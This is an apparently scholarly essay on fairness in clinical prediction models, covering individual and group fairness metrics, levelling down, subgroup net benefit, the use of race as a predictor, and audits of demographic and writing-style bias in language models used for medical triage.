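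We can represent the strength of each claim as a distance from an ideal candidate for the slot, with a stronger claim meaning a shorter distance. The committee ranks neither Joan nor Ruth above the other, before or after the good news, so the two must be equally far from the ideal both times. But the news strengthened only Ruth's claim, so she must now be closer than before, while Joan's distance stays the same. No set of numbers can satisfy all these conditions. Philosophers call such values incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure.

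The argument is valid, but it assumes that distance from an ideal measures the strength of a claim. Dwork and colleagues note that a metric built from several attributes need not rank people by quality. The committee could decide that Joan's and Ruth's chances should differ by no more than 0.2 without settling whose claim is stronger. That figure would be somewhat arbitrary, as the points in the kidney formula were. Fleisher's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a precise metric, but a weaker reason to think that hospitals cannot use one.

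### Individuals and groups

Researchers often say that individual fairness conflicts with tests that compare groups. The sepsis alert seems to be an example, because lowering the threshold for one group would help it pass the equal opportunity test but would also mean treating patients with the same score differently.

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle. His example is a college that believes adversity costs applicants from one group about 100 points on an admissions test. The college can treat an applicant from that group who scores 1,500 as similar to an applicant from another group who scores 1,600. Similarly, if unrecorded symptoms lower the sepsis scores of patients who need an interpreter by about ten percentage points, a patient who needs an interpreter and scores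 20% is similar to one who doesn't and scores 30%. Under this similarity metric, separate thresholds for the two groups treat like cases alike. A hospital that accepts the fair-opportunity rule can therefore build that rule into the metric.

Dwork and colleagues worked out how far the results for two groups can differ when a model is individually fair. Suppose half the patients in one group and a fifth in another have severe knee pain, and everyone else has mild pain. Suppose also that the metric sets a distance of 0.4 between a patient with severe pain and one with mild pain, and 0 between patients with the same level of pain. The shares with severe pain differ by 0.3, so the groups' referral rates can differ by at most 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. In general, the limit is the smallest average distance we would have to move the people in one group to make it match the other.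 Individual fairness thus guarantees similar rates only if the two groups are close under the metric.

Binns is right that individual and group fairness tests can express the same moral concern. But people who disagree about why the groups differ will also disagree about the metric. If one doctor attributes a group's low sepsis scores to poor records and another to milder illness, they will disagree about whether separate thresholds are fair to individuals.

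Binns adds that the name "individual fairness" overstates how individual the treatment is. Under an older ideal of individual justice in law and philosophy, each person's case should be judged on its own facts, without generalising from other people. An individually fair model still generalises, because it gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, in effect sorting people into very small groups.

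### When the data leave out the difference

A metric can only use differences that somebody has recorded. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that this leads algorithms to break the like-cases rule in an unjust society, even when their predictions are accurate. They imagine a lender whose model correctly predicts who will default. One applicant is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no reliable childcare. Another has the same credit risk but has faced no comparable disadvantage. The model treats them alike, although injustice explains the first applicant's risk and not the second's.

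In statistical terms, injustice is a confounder because it affects both the model's inputs and the outcome the model predicts. For example, a US loan applicant's postcode may predict default because lenders once refused to serve that neighbourhood, which may also have left the applicant with less money. The predictions remain accurate as long as the injustice lasts, so checking their accuracy will not reveal the injustice.

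Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that such a model is unjust in its procedure as well as its results. Most people would grant that applying one formula to everyone can have unjust results, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach also claim that the formula is inconsistent, because it treats unlike cases alike. This directly challenges the assumption that algorithms are good at procedural impartiality.

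The argument fits the care-programme score closely, since that score gave similar scores to patients with very different needs. Its implications are less clear when two patients have the same need for different reasons. If one man's knees are worn out from laying floors and another's from skiing, a doctor would normally refer both, whereas Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach would offer the disadvantaged borrower better terms. Another of their arguments applies better to medicine: the same refusal can do more harm to one person than to another, and the floor layer may lose his income without an operation.

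One recommendation is that people who use models keep asking what the data leave out, consider options beyond the model's yes or no, and give disadvantaged applicants the benefit of the doubt while gathering more information. A lender can do this by approving extra loans, but a care programme with a fixed number of places cannot admit extra patients, so it has more reason to look for the missing information before deciding.

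### The knee-pain study

In 2021, Emma Pierson and colleagues studied racial differences in pain from knee arthritis. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and most of the gap remains when researchers compare patients with the same X-ray grade. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another is that the grade misses a cause inside the knee. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, point out that the Kellgren-Lawrence scale used for grading was developed decades ago among white British patients, whose lives and perhaps bodies differed from those of Americans today.

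Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict pain from the X-ray image. As labels, they used the patients' own answers to a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, such as straightening the knee, instead of the usual radiologist's grade. About 20% of the patients were Black, and many had low incomes.

The standard grade accounted for 9% of the gap in pain between Black and white patients, while the model's score accounted for 43%. If Black patients' pain were 10 points worse on average, the gap would be 9.1 points among patients with the same grade and 5.7 points among patients with the same model score.

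The new label changed which cases counted as alike. Joan and Peter have the same grade, so a metric based on the grade puts them at a distance of 0. The model might give their X-rays different scores without seeing either patient's own report, because it learned from other patients which image features tend to go with pain.

This is good evidence that the grade was missing something visible in the images, and that doctors who relied on it were treating some unlike knees as alike. The new score does not explain the remaining 57% of the gap, which may come from features that X-rays don't show or from causes outside the knee. The model is opaque, so nobody knows exactly which features it uses. Grote and Keeling think the new score might make more Black patients eligible for surgery when they would otherwise have been given opioids, but the study did not follow patients to see whether this happened.

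The model might also be more accurate for Black patients than for white ones. Grote and Keeling stress that this is speculation, but argue that using such a model could still be permissible, because patients have a complaint only if the doctor's final decision is unfair. A doctor who knows that the model is less reliable for white patients can rely more on other evidence about them. This is reasonable in theory, though Grote and Keeling admit that opaque models and short appointments make it hard.

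### Who could supply the distances?

The lack of a metric has been the main obstacle to using individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggested that medicine might already have the beginnings of one in AALIM, a system that helped cardiologists find earlier patients similar to their current one. Fleisher replies that a system built for diagnosis is unlikely to include the necessary moral judgements. Two patients may have the same heart condition, but one has nobody at home to help her recover. The metric would have to reflect whether that difference matters.

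Another approach is to ask people to compare pairs of patients. A clinic with 1,000 patients has 499,500 pairs, far too many for a panel to compare, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) proposes asking experts about a small sample of pairs. It acknowledges that no sample can guarantee fairness for every pair and offers a weaker guarantee. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, describes how to ask a human judge a limited number of questions and use the answers to estimate distances between people the judge has never seen. Both papers describe general methods rather than metrics that clinicians or patients have agreed on.

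Ilvento assumes that the judge knows the field well and has no explicit biases. Fleisher objects that people also have biases they are unaware of. Averaging over many judges removes random errors, but it preserves errors that most of them share. Shared errors are a serious worry when clinicians judge pain. Grote and Keeling cite research in which clinicians wrongly believed that Black people have thicker skin and feel less pain. A panel of such clinicians might rate a Black patient with severe pain as similar to a white patient with mild pain, and a model that followed their metric would then have to give the two similar chances of treatment.

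The knee study avoided this problem by asking patients about their own pain, which they know better than anyone else. But their answers establish only how much pain they report, and someone still has to decide how much a difference in pain should count. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that similarity between people is an essentially contested idea, so appealing to what society agrees on hides the difficulty. A surgeon might set the distance between Joan and Peter at 0.2 and a patients' group might set it at 0.6, even if both accepted every pain score.

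## How benefit, harm and patient choice change the fairness test

A model can satisfy both equal opportunity and individual fairness while serving everyone equally badly. Those tests come from the principle of justice, but a clinic that used such a model would still fail its patients on beneficence and non-maleficence. Respect for autonomy also matters, because some predictions help patients make their own decisions and others help a hospital choose between patients.

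### Levelling down

Levelling down means reaching equality by making some people worse off and nobody better off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that it normally results from enforcing tests such as equal opportunity. These tests require only that the groups' rates match, at whatever level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that passes, and the easiest way to pass is often to raise one group's rate a little and lower the other's.

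A hypothetical lung cancer model shows how this happens. Each of two groups has 1,000 people, of whom 100 will develop cancer. The model sorts people into risk bands, but it is worse at separating those who will develop cancer from those who won't in group 2 because that group's records are poorer.

| | People in the band | Will develop cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1, top band | 80 | 70 |
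| Group 1, middle band | 36 | 20 |
| Group 1, everyone else | 884 | 10 |
| Group 2, top band | 70 | 60 |
| Group 2, second band | 22 | 10 |
| Group 2, third band | 100 | 20 |
| Group 2, everyone else | 808 | 10 |

To make as few errors as possible, the developers flag a band only if more than half of its members will develop cancer. The model then finds 90% of future cancers in group 1 and 60% in group 2. The developers could change this in several ways:

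| Policy | Found in group 1 | Found in group 2 | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness test | 90% | 60% | 50 | 36 | 86 |
| Raise group 2 only | 90% | 70% | 40 | 48 | 88 |
| Equalise at 70% | 70% | 70% | 60 | 32 | 92 |
| Equalise at 90% | 90% | 90% | 20 | 128 | 148 |

Developers who want the most accurate model that passes the equal opportunity test will set sensitivity at 70% for both groups. Compared with raising sensitivity only in group 2, this misses 20 more cancers in group 1 and finds no additional cancers in group 2. It also misses more cancers than the original model.

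The trouble comes partly from counting a missed cancer as no worse than a false alarm. Suppose that a missed cancer does as much harm as ten false alarms. The clinic should then flag anyone whose risk is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, since at that risk the expected harm of the two errors is equal. With this threshold the model flags group 2's third band as well, and finds 90% of cancers in both groups without anyone having enforced equality. (The rates match exactly only because of the numbers chosen here.)

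Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. Each time, the worse-served group's rate rose and the better-served group's fell. They also cite computer vision research in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap between groups by finding fewer positive cases in every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so readers cannot tell whether anyone benefited.

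Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose a minimum rate, such as finding at least 70% of cancers in every group. Raising group 2 only would pass. A minimum rate is a standard of non-comparative justice, much like Beauchamp and Childress's decent minimum, and they share the difficulty that someone has to set the level. A minimum rate also allows a hospital to leave the remaining gap of 20 percentage points indefinitely. Auditors should therefore keep measuring the gap as a warning sign, as Mittelstadt and colleagues accept.

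The objection to levelling down applies only to losses that help nobody. When a care programme with 160 places takes a smaller share of one group to make room for patients from another, the second group benefits, so the hospital has to decide whether the exchange is fair.

### Enforcing parity on clinical models

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, with a penalty for differences between groups' predictions. In nearly all of the combinations, the penalty worsened several measures of performance within groups. In a later paper, described in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Pfohl and others found that building fairness into training typically brought no greater net benefit to patients. They advised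 developers to train models in the ordinary way and adjust the thresholds afterwards.

Recent results are more mixed. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares six strategies on a public set of chest X-rays. The strategies did not differ significantly in how much accuracy varied between groups, but one was clearly the least accurate for the worst-served group. Choosing it would have reduced accuracy for those patients without any measurable gain in equality. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), by contrast, techniques for reducing bias mostly left performance stable, though they reduced it more on brain scans than on chest X-rays.

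The best counterexample to levelling down is a model that predicts survival from prostate cancer. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* reports results for a training method that concentrates on whichever group the model serves worst. The method reduced calibration error, where 0 is perfect, from 0.518 to 0.299 for Black patients and from 0.437 to 0.427 overall. The error rose only modestly for white and Asian patients. However, both the original model and the new one were badly calibrated for everyone.

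In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) tested minimum rates on images of skin disease. They trained 21 classifiers, adjusted each on a different part of the data to meet the minimum, and took a majority vote. They scored each method by averaging the best accuracy it could reach as the required minimum rose from 50% to 100%. On the hardest dataset, in which the smallest group had only 60 positive cases, their method scored 67.7% and ordinary training 51.3%. They also enforced equal opportunity on eye images for glaucoma, which cut the gap between racial groups from 6% to under 5% and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Parity need not reduce accuracy much, but helping the worst-served group directly looks like a safer aim than penalising differences.

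*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to protect accuracy. Building on the impossibility results, it takes a weighted sum of a model's miscalibration within groups and the differences between groups in the average scores it gives to ill people and to healthy people. If the model is calibrated overall, this total depends only on its accuracy and on how much the groups differ to begin with. An adjustment that leaves accuracy unchanged can therefore only exchange one kind of unfairness for another, while an adjustment that reduces accuracy increases the total. A clinic that cares mainly about missed cancers might still accept a larger total to miss fewer of them.

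### Measuring benefit directly

Net benefit counts what a model's decisions do for patients. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapted it for comparing groups. With *t* for the threshold and *N* for the number of people, the usual formula is

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) / *N*

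At a threshold of 1/11, each false positive cancels a tenth of a true positive, which matches the harms in the lung cancer example. This formula gives every group a score of zero if nobody gets treatment, although a group with more disease would then suffer more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore add the share of the group without the disease:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − *p* + *λ* × net benefit

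Here *p* is the share who have or will develop the disease, and *λ* is how much of the harm treatment prevents.

They applied the formula to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large research database, using a model that refers people at risk of type 2 diabetes to a lifestyle programme. Per 10,000 people, the score with no referrals was 9,801 for white people and 9,380 for Asian people. Using the model raised these scores to 9,808 and 9,435, so both groups gained and the gap shrank by 48. Referring a random 5% of people also shrank the gap, by 25, but only by harming both groups with needless referrals, so an auditor who looked only at the gap would mistake this policy for an improvement.

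### Shared decisions and rationed care

Even a threshold that weighs benefit against harm may be wrong for a particular patient, because people accept different risks. In *Predictably unequal*, Paulus and Kent (2020) distinguish decisions where the patient and the clinician both want an accurate prediction from decisions where the patient wants a particular result. A woman deciding whether to take a statin has no reason to hope for a high or a low risk score. A man who needs a kidney wants to rank high on the list, and a parent whom a hospital is screening for child abuse wants a low score. Paulus and Kent call the last two decisions "polar" because one end of the scale is always better for the person being scored.

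Suppose two women each have a 10% risk of a heart attack in the next ten years. Ann hates taking pills and would accept a statin only if her risk were above 15%. Beth, whose father died of a heart attack, would take a statin if her risk were 5% or higher. Ann should therefore refuse the drug and Beth should accept it, so no single threshold would suit both. But if a model understates risk in Beth's ethnic group and puts hers at 4%, she will turn down a drug she would have wanted. Respect for autonomy therefore requires that predictions be calibrated in every group and that patients choose their own thresholds.

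Equal true positive rates would be a poor aim when patients choose whether to take statins. If people in one group dislike pills more than people in another, a smaller share of those heading for a heart attack will take statins, even if nobody has wronged them. A clinic could equalise the rates only by pressing people to choose differently or by misleading them about their risks. It should still find out why the groups choose differently, since the reason might be a justified distrust of doctors.

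When patients compete for a scarce kidney or a place on a care programme, an accurate prediction is not enough to decide who should get it. Paulus and Kent think parity is relevant in these cases, and describe two responses. A hospital can keep race and its proxies out of the model and use only well-established causes of the outcome, or it can leave the model alone and correct the results, for example with separate thresholds for different groups. Correcting the results requires deciding how large a difference between groups is tolerable.

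Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues also studied lung cancer screening, with scans for at most 3% of people. Across the best available thresholds, overall net benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while benefit in the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A health system that accepts the fair-opportunity rule could therefore help deprived patients a good deal with little loss of overall benefit, though other people would get fewer scans.

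Paulus and Kent go further, arguing that fairness is not at issue when patient and doctor share an aim. They would say that the model that misled Beth is biased but not unfair. Their view of fairness seems too narrow, because she bears a disadvantage she does not deserve, which would be unfair under the fair-opportunity rule. The two kinds of decision also overlap. As Paulus and Kent acknowledge, doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose a drug dose and to prioritise patients for transplants.

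### Race as a predictor

Paulus and Kent use their distinction to decide when a model should include race. In shared decisions, they would include it if it improves predictions, since a model without it mostly reflects outcomes in the majority. In rationing, they would leave it out even if it made the model more accurate. The diabetes model supports their advice on shared decisions. Without ethnicity as a predictor, it underestimated Asian people's risk, and their gain fell from 55 to 23 per 10,000.

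*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes a calculator that, from 2007, estimated the chance of a successful vaginal birth for women who had previously had a caesarean. It gave African American and Hispanic women lower estimates. The woman and her doctor were meant to share the decision, but the calculator steered non-white women disproportionately towards surgery. The lower success rates probably reflected income, education and insurance. Calibration would not have prevented the harm, because a prediction can match a group's past outcomes and still give doctors a reason to repeat them. The calculator's developers removed race in 2021.

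Race has also affected rationing. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) reports that race-adjusted equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in getting onto transplant lists. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) discusses an index that rates kidneys from Black donors as more likely to fail. Fewer of those kidneys then qualify for transplant, which hurts Black recipients because close matches are more common within a racial group. Genetic differences may explain some of the extra risk, so Liu and colleagues suggest using the genetic factors instead of race, which would keep the useful information without treating every Black donor alike.

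Expert guidance has mostly moved towards removing race from clinical algorithms. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, medical specialty societies across the United States have acted to end its use. In 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided that doctors should not consider race or ethnicity when interpreting lung function tests, after doing so had left lung disease undiagnosed in many Black patients. The panel's decision goes beyond Paulus and Kent's advice, since these tests often serve the patient's own care.

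However, removing race does not guarantee better outcomes. *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models* (Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) examines UTICalc, which estimates the risk of a urinary infection in feverish children under two. If the risk is 2% or more, it recommends taking urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. In 2022 its developers replaced race with the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. The new version came significantly closer to equal opportunity. Among 112 Black children, it recommended a catheter for 27 who had not previously received that recommendation and stopped recommending one for 7. Among 180 other children, it added the recommendation for 8 and removed it for 35.

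Anderson and colleagues then estimated how well the resulting decisions would turn out, on a scale based on costs to insurers and families. The average was 0.950 for both versions. The gap between Black and other children fell from 0.015 to 0.007. They report this change as not significant (p = 0.44) and conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes. That conclusion is too strong for a sample this small, and the p-value is hard to reconcile with their own figures, which put the change at about three times its standard deviation. The study still shows why the choice of values matters. A parent who dreads the catheter would want a different threshold from one who dreads a missed infection, and dollar costs reflect neither preference well.

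### Models that work better for disadvantaged patients

Grote and Keeling would allow a model to be more accurate for a group that medicine has served badly, if the doctor's final decisions are fair. They call such models "affirmative algorithms". In their example, a doctor judges knee pain correctly for 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while a model is correct for 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients. They assume that averaging the two judgements would give 80% for both groups. Using the model for Black patients and the doctor for white patients would give 90% for both.

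Averaging is equally accurate for both groups but needlessly lowers accuracy for white patients by ten percentage points. Separating patients by race is also equal, and more accurate, but Grote and Keeling reject it because sending Black patients to a machine while white patients see a doctor could be degrading. It would also give the doctor no reason to correct her own biases. They prefer that the doctor and the model both assess every X-ray, and that she defer to the model when she is unsure and its confidence is high. This could also reach 90% accuracy for both groups, provided that the doctor and the model each have low confidence when they are likely to be wrong.

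That condition is hard to meet. Grote and Keeling cite evidence that inexperienced clinicians rely too much on algorithms, and a criminal justice experiment in which people judged Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A doctor might therefore discount the model for the patients it was meant to help. They suggest countering her biases by having the model show her which parts of the image it relied on, and by having her continue to diagnose some Black patients herself under supervision.

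Another objection is that a technical fix may distract from the causes of poor health. Grote and Keeling reply that the model needs a clear purpose, regular audits and trials in real clinics, and that the patients it affects should help shape it. They also admit that more surgery could do harm if the extra pain comes from stress or heavy work instead of the knee. Non-maleficence therefore requires evidence about how patients fare after surgery, which accuracy figures do not provide.

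Beneficence offers a simpler defence of the model. If the model is more accurate than the doctor for Black patients, reducing its accuracy for them to match its accuracy for white patients would be levelling down. It would be better to improve the model for white patients or rely on the doctor for those patients. When the model serves a minority group worse, improving it usually means collecting more of that group's data. In *On Algorithmic Fairness in Medical Practice*, Grote and Keeling warn that this exposes minority patients to greater privacy risks, so they may be treated unfairly whether or not they share their records.

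## Language models that read what patients say

Most of the clinical models described so far use images or coded fields such as diagnoses, bills and test results. If the man who stopped coming to his appointments is in the data, such a model has only a record of his missed visits. If he writes to the clinic to explain that his shifts changed in March and nobody rang him back, the model has no field for the explanation. Proponents of narrative medicine think such explanations matter, so they had good reason to doubt that the model could treat him fairly.

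A large language model, which learns to produce text from huge amounts of it, can take in his whole message. That removes one part of the narrative objection, that the system never receives the story. Health systems now use these models to sort patients' messages and draft clinical notes, and patients ask them for advice directly. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, that language models handled missing data in emergency triage better than conventional machine learning did.

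It is not yet clear how well the models read what they receive. Researchers usually test this by keeping the medical facts the same and changing either how the record describes the patient or how the patient writes.

### Changing the description

In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) tested nine models on 500 emergency cases, each written in 24 versions. One version had no social information, and each of the others placed the patient in a different group, such as Black, homeless or high-income. The models answered four questions about every version, on urgency, further tests, treatment and mental health assessment, for a total of 432,000 answers. The final study used 1,000 cases and 32 versions of each. It produced more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

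The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. They also recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups. A patient who has an invasive procedure because he is labelled as homeless can complain of harm as well as of unequal treatment, but an audit that counted only missed illnesses would not include his case.

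The pattern also appears outside Western models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, estimated that women needed less pain medication.

Omar and colleagues found bias in all nine models, whatever their size. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested models that a hospital can run on its own computers. They gave each model records of 352 children's emergency visits and asked it to rate the urgency of each visit on a five-level scale. Then they added a single phrase to the record, for example that the family needed an interpreter, and asked again. They explicitly told the models to ignore such information. The table shows how often phrases about race or language changed the rating in four of the models.

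| Model | Ratings that changed | Became less urgent | Became more urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with extra training on triage | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 10% | 9% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT, adapted for medicine | 40% | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the largest | 53% | 21% | 32% |

Extra training on triage cases made the ratings steadier, but greater model size and general medical training did not. The improvement held on a separate set of 245 textbook-style cases. However, most of the extra training used nurses' ratings as labels, and Aljohani and colleagues cite research in which nurses' ratings differed by patients' race, language and insurance. A model could learn to ignore an added phrase and still reproduce those differences from the rest of the record.

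These percentages also overstate prejudice. In the Qwen model without extra training, a phrase saying that the patient spoke English changed 19% of ratings, compared with 26% for a phrase about needing an interpreter, so much of the instability apparently came from adding any phrase. The direction of the changes is more informative, because the phrase about English mostly made ratings less urgent while the one about an interpreter mostly made them more urgent.

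In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) have the same difficulty. They added each of six descriptions of race and sex to the start of 150 medical exam questions, and six models changed 20% of their 5,400 answers. But if a question did not open with an age, the added sentence gave the patient's age as 45, even when the case concerned a newborn, so some of the changed answers may simply reflect confusion.

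People can also disagree about which changes are mistakes. When Aljohani and colleagues added that there were concerns about a child's safety at home, the ordinary Qwen model changed 35% of its ratings, nearly always to a more urgent one. The version with extra training changed only 4%. The second model did better by the test's standard because the instructions had ruled this information out, although the researchers accept that it may sometimes be clinically relevant. A care ethicist might agree that the child should not be seen sooner for a sprained wrist, but she would want somebody to respond to what the family had said.

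The researchers checked that the retrained model still responded to added medical findings, such as severe pain, so it had not learned to ignore everything. They did not test whether it could identify patients who needed a social worker rather than to be seen sooner. Such experiments therefore work best when the model has one narrow task and everyone agrees on what is irrelevant to it.

### Changing how the patient writes

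In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written without changing their medical content. They added typing errors, extra spaces, and uncertain or colourful language, and swapped or removed signs of gender. They chose the changes to resemble how vulnerable patients write. For example, typing errors represented patients with limited English, and uncertain language represented patients with health anxiety. They then asked four models, including GPT-4, whether each patient should manage at home, come in, or have a test or other resource.

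MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports that advice to manage at home rose by 7 to 9% across the nine kinds of altered message, and that colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for women and were more likely to tell them to stay at home, even after the researchers had removed every explicit sign of gender, presumably because something else in the text still revealed it.

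Critics of narrative ethics worried that relying on stories would favour people who tell them well. With language models the advantage is cruder, since a patient can lose an appointment because of bad spelling. This clearly violates the fair-opportunity rule if the patient misspells words because they are writing in a second language.

A newer test gave a more mixed result. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the researchers collected 960 responses and found no significant effect of race or gender. But the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, and its advice shifted towards less urgent care when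 the description played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If 10% of patients would otherwise have got the less urgent advice, an odds ratio that large would raise the share to about 57%.

An audit of ChatGPT Health that varied only race and gender would have found little bias. But some people play down their symptoms more than others, out of stoicism, embarrassment or fear of wasting a doctor's time. If one group does this more often, it will get worse advice, even though the model responds identically to identical words.

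Patients can also mislead a model by being too definite. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to real health questions and found that the models faltered when messages were highly emotional. If a patient asked about lymphoma, a model tended to discuss lymphoma without first asking about other symptoms, as a doctor normally would. Even when GPT-5 corrected a false assumption, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text in three of ten responses. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) adds that models may misinterpret clinical details that patients give in everyday language.

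It is unclear whether newer models do better. ChatGPT Health showed no significant race effect, which is encouraging, but a study of 960 responses could miss a small effect that 1.7 million would reveal, and the two studies used different cases. Most of the other models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. Among the models tested, however, larger models were not fairer, so hospitals should not assume that an upgrade will fix the problem.

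### The record as a source

Clinicians decide what goes into a patient's record before a model reads it. "Patient claims severe pain" gives the same fact as "patient reports severe pain" but invites doubt, and researchers call such wording stigmatizing language. Clinicians who falsely believe that Black patients feel less pain may well express such doubt in their notes. The next doctor, or a model, then reads the doubt as if it were information about the patient.

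Notes can also be unfair because of what they omit. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem* describes models that inferred patients' race from clinicians' notes, so that hospitals could look for disparities where nobody had recorded race properly. The models performed better for some racial groups than for others. Group size did not fully explain the gap, which tracked differences in how clinicians documented patients. Penalising unequal error rates during training narrowed the gap in some models but made others less accurate or unstable, and it cannot supply information that the notes leave out.

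AI systems increasingly write the record too. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* reports that England's National Health Service approved 19 scribe suppliers in 2026. It also summarises an article in *The Lancet* by Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods, who call scribes "narrative technologies" because they select and reshape what patients say. According to Durham University, the three scholars think a scribe works more like a second clinician than a stenographer. A note may leave out a patient's hesitation or the worry behind a question, and patients may say less when they know a machine is recording them.

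This argument is about what could happen, and it needs a comparison with the notes doctors write themselves. Hurried doctors also leave out hesitation. A scribe working from a recording might write "reports" where a sceptical doctor would have written "claims", although a scribe that also drew on old notes could copy the doubt into new ones. Purkayastha and colleagues provide weak evidence that models add stereotypes of their own. They used another language model to check the models' explanations, and it counted 3,128 signs of stereotyping. But no clinician checked that model's work, and it put well over half of the signs in a category called "Other".

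There is better evidence on how AI-written accounts affect the people who read them. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in simulated consultations based on 100 written cases, then summarised the patient's answers. Medical students who read the summaries recommended managing at home over 30% more, and tests and other resources about 20% less, than students who read the original cases. One likely reason is that the simulated doctor never asked about some of the relevant facts, or the summary understated them. AI scribes in clinics record questions from real doctors, so the effect may be smaller there. Still, a fluent summary with no false statements can make a patient seem less ill.

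### A coherent but false story

The "double noise" argument describes a related danger that arises from two sources of error. Algorithms simplify incomplete data, and people judge the same evidence differently. If somebody accepts an algorithm's output without asking for context, the errors reinforce each other, and a coherent but false story replaces scattered facts.

In the main example, which is fictional, an office worker named Leo is hiding her treatment for breast cancer. For two weeks she logs in late, takes more breaks and responds less in meetings. Her employer's monitoring software records all of this accurately but combines it into an assessment of cognitive decline. Her manager believes the assessment, and Leo loses her job before anyone asks her what is wrong.

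Another example is a stroke model built from synthetic data meant for teaching. It was 95.4% accurate but missed all 71 strokes in the test set, much like the sepsis alert that never sounds. A different model, trained on data balanced between the two outcomes, found 42 of the strokes but raised 457 false alarms.

Leo's case illustrates the narrative objection, and a language model could easily do something similar. It might summarize a patient's four missed visits as "disengaged from care since March", which sounds like a fact about his character. Models can also fill gaps with learned associations. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms* reports that GPT-4, when asked to invent patients with 15 cardiovascular conditions, overrepresented men in 14 of them.

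The stroke example fits less well. That model produced no narrative, and it missed the strokes because they were rare in its data. Counting its errors reveals the failure without any theory of narrative. The word "double" is also too strong, since a second reader with independent judgement often catches the first one's mistakes. Leo's manager made things worse by deferring to the software. The proposed remedy is feedback, which lets patients and clinicians question and correct an output before it becomes a decision. This is sensible and would have saved Leo's job, but nobody yet knows how much it would reduce errors in real clinics.

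### Comparing models with human readers

Language models are fairly compared with real clinicians, who have limited time. In MIT News, Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both studies that altered patients' messages, says that models are fragile to changes that human clinicians are not. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than it looks. In the MedPerturb study, 36 medical students and four models judged messages after researchers changed the patient's gender or tone. Gourabathina and colleagues measured steadiness by mutual information, which is how much the answer to one version of a case reveals about the answer to the other.

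The measure misleads when a model almost always gives the same answer. A model that orders a test for every patient, whatever the wording, is perfectly consistent, but its mutual information is zero because its answers have no variation to predict. The models in the study recommended tests or other resources for nearly everyone and managing at home for almost nobody, so they would have scored low even if they had hardly changed their answers.

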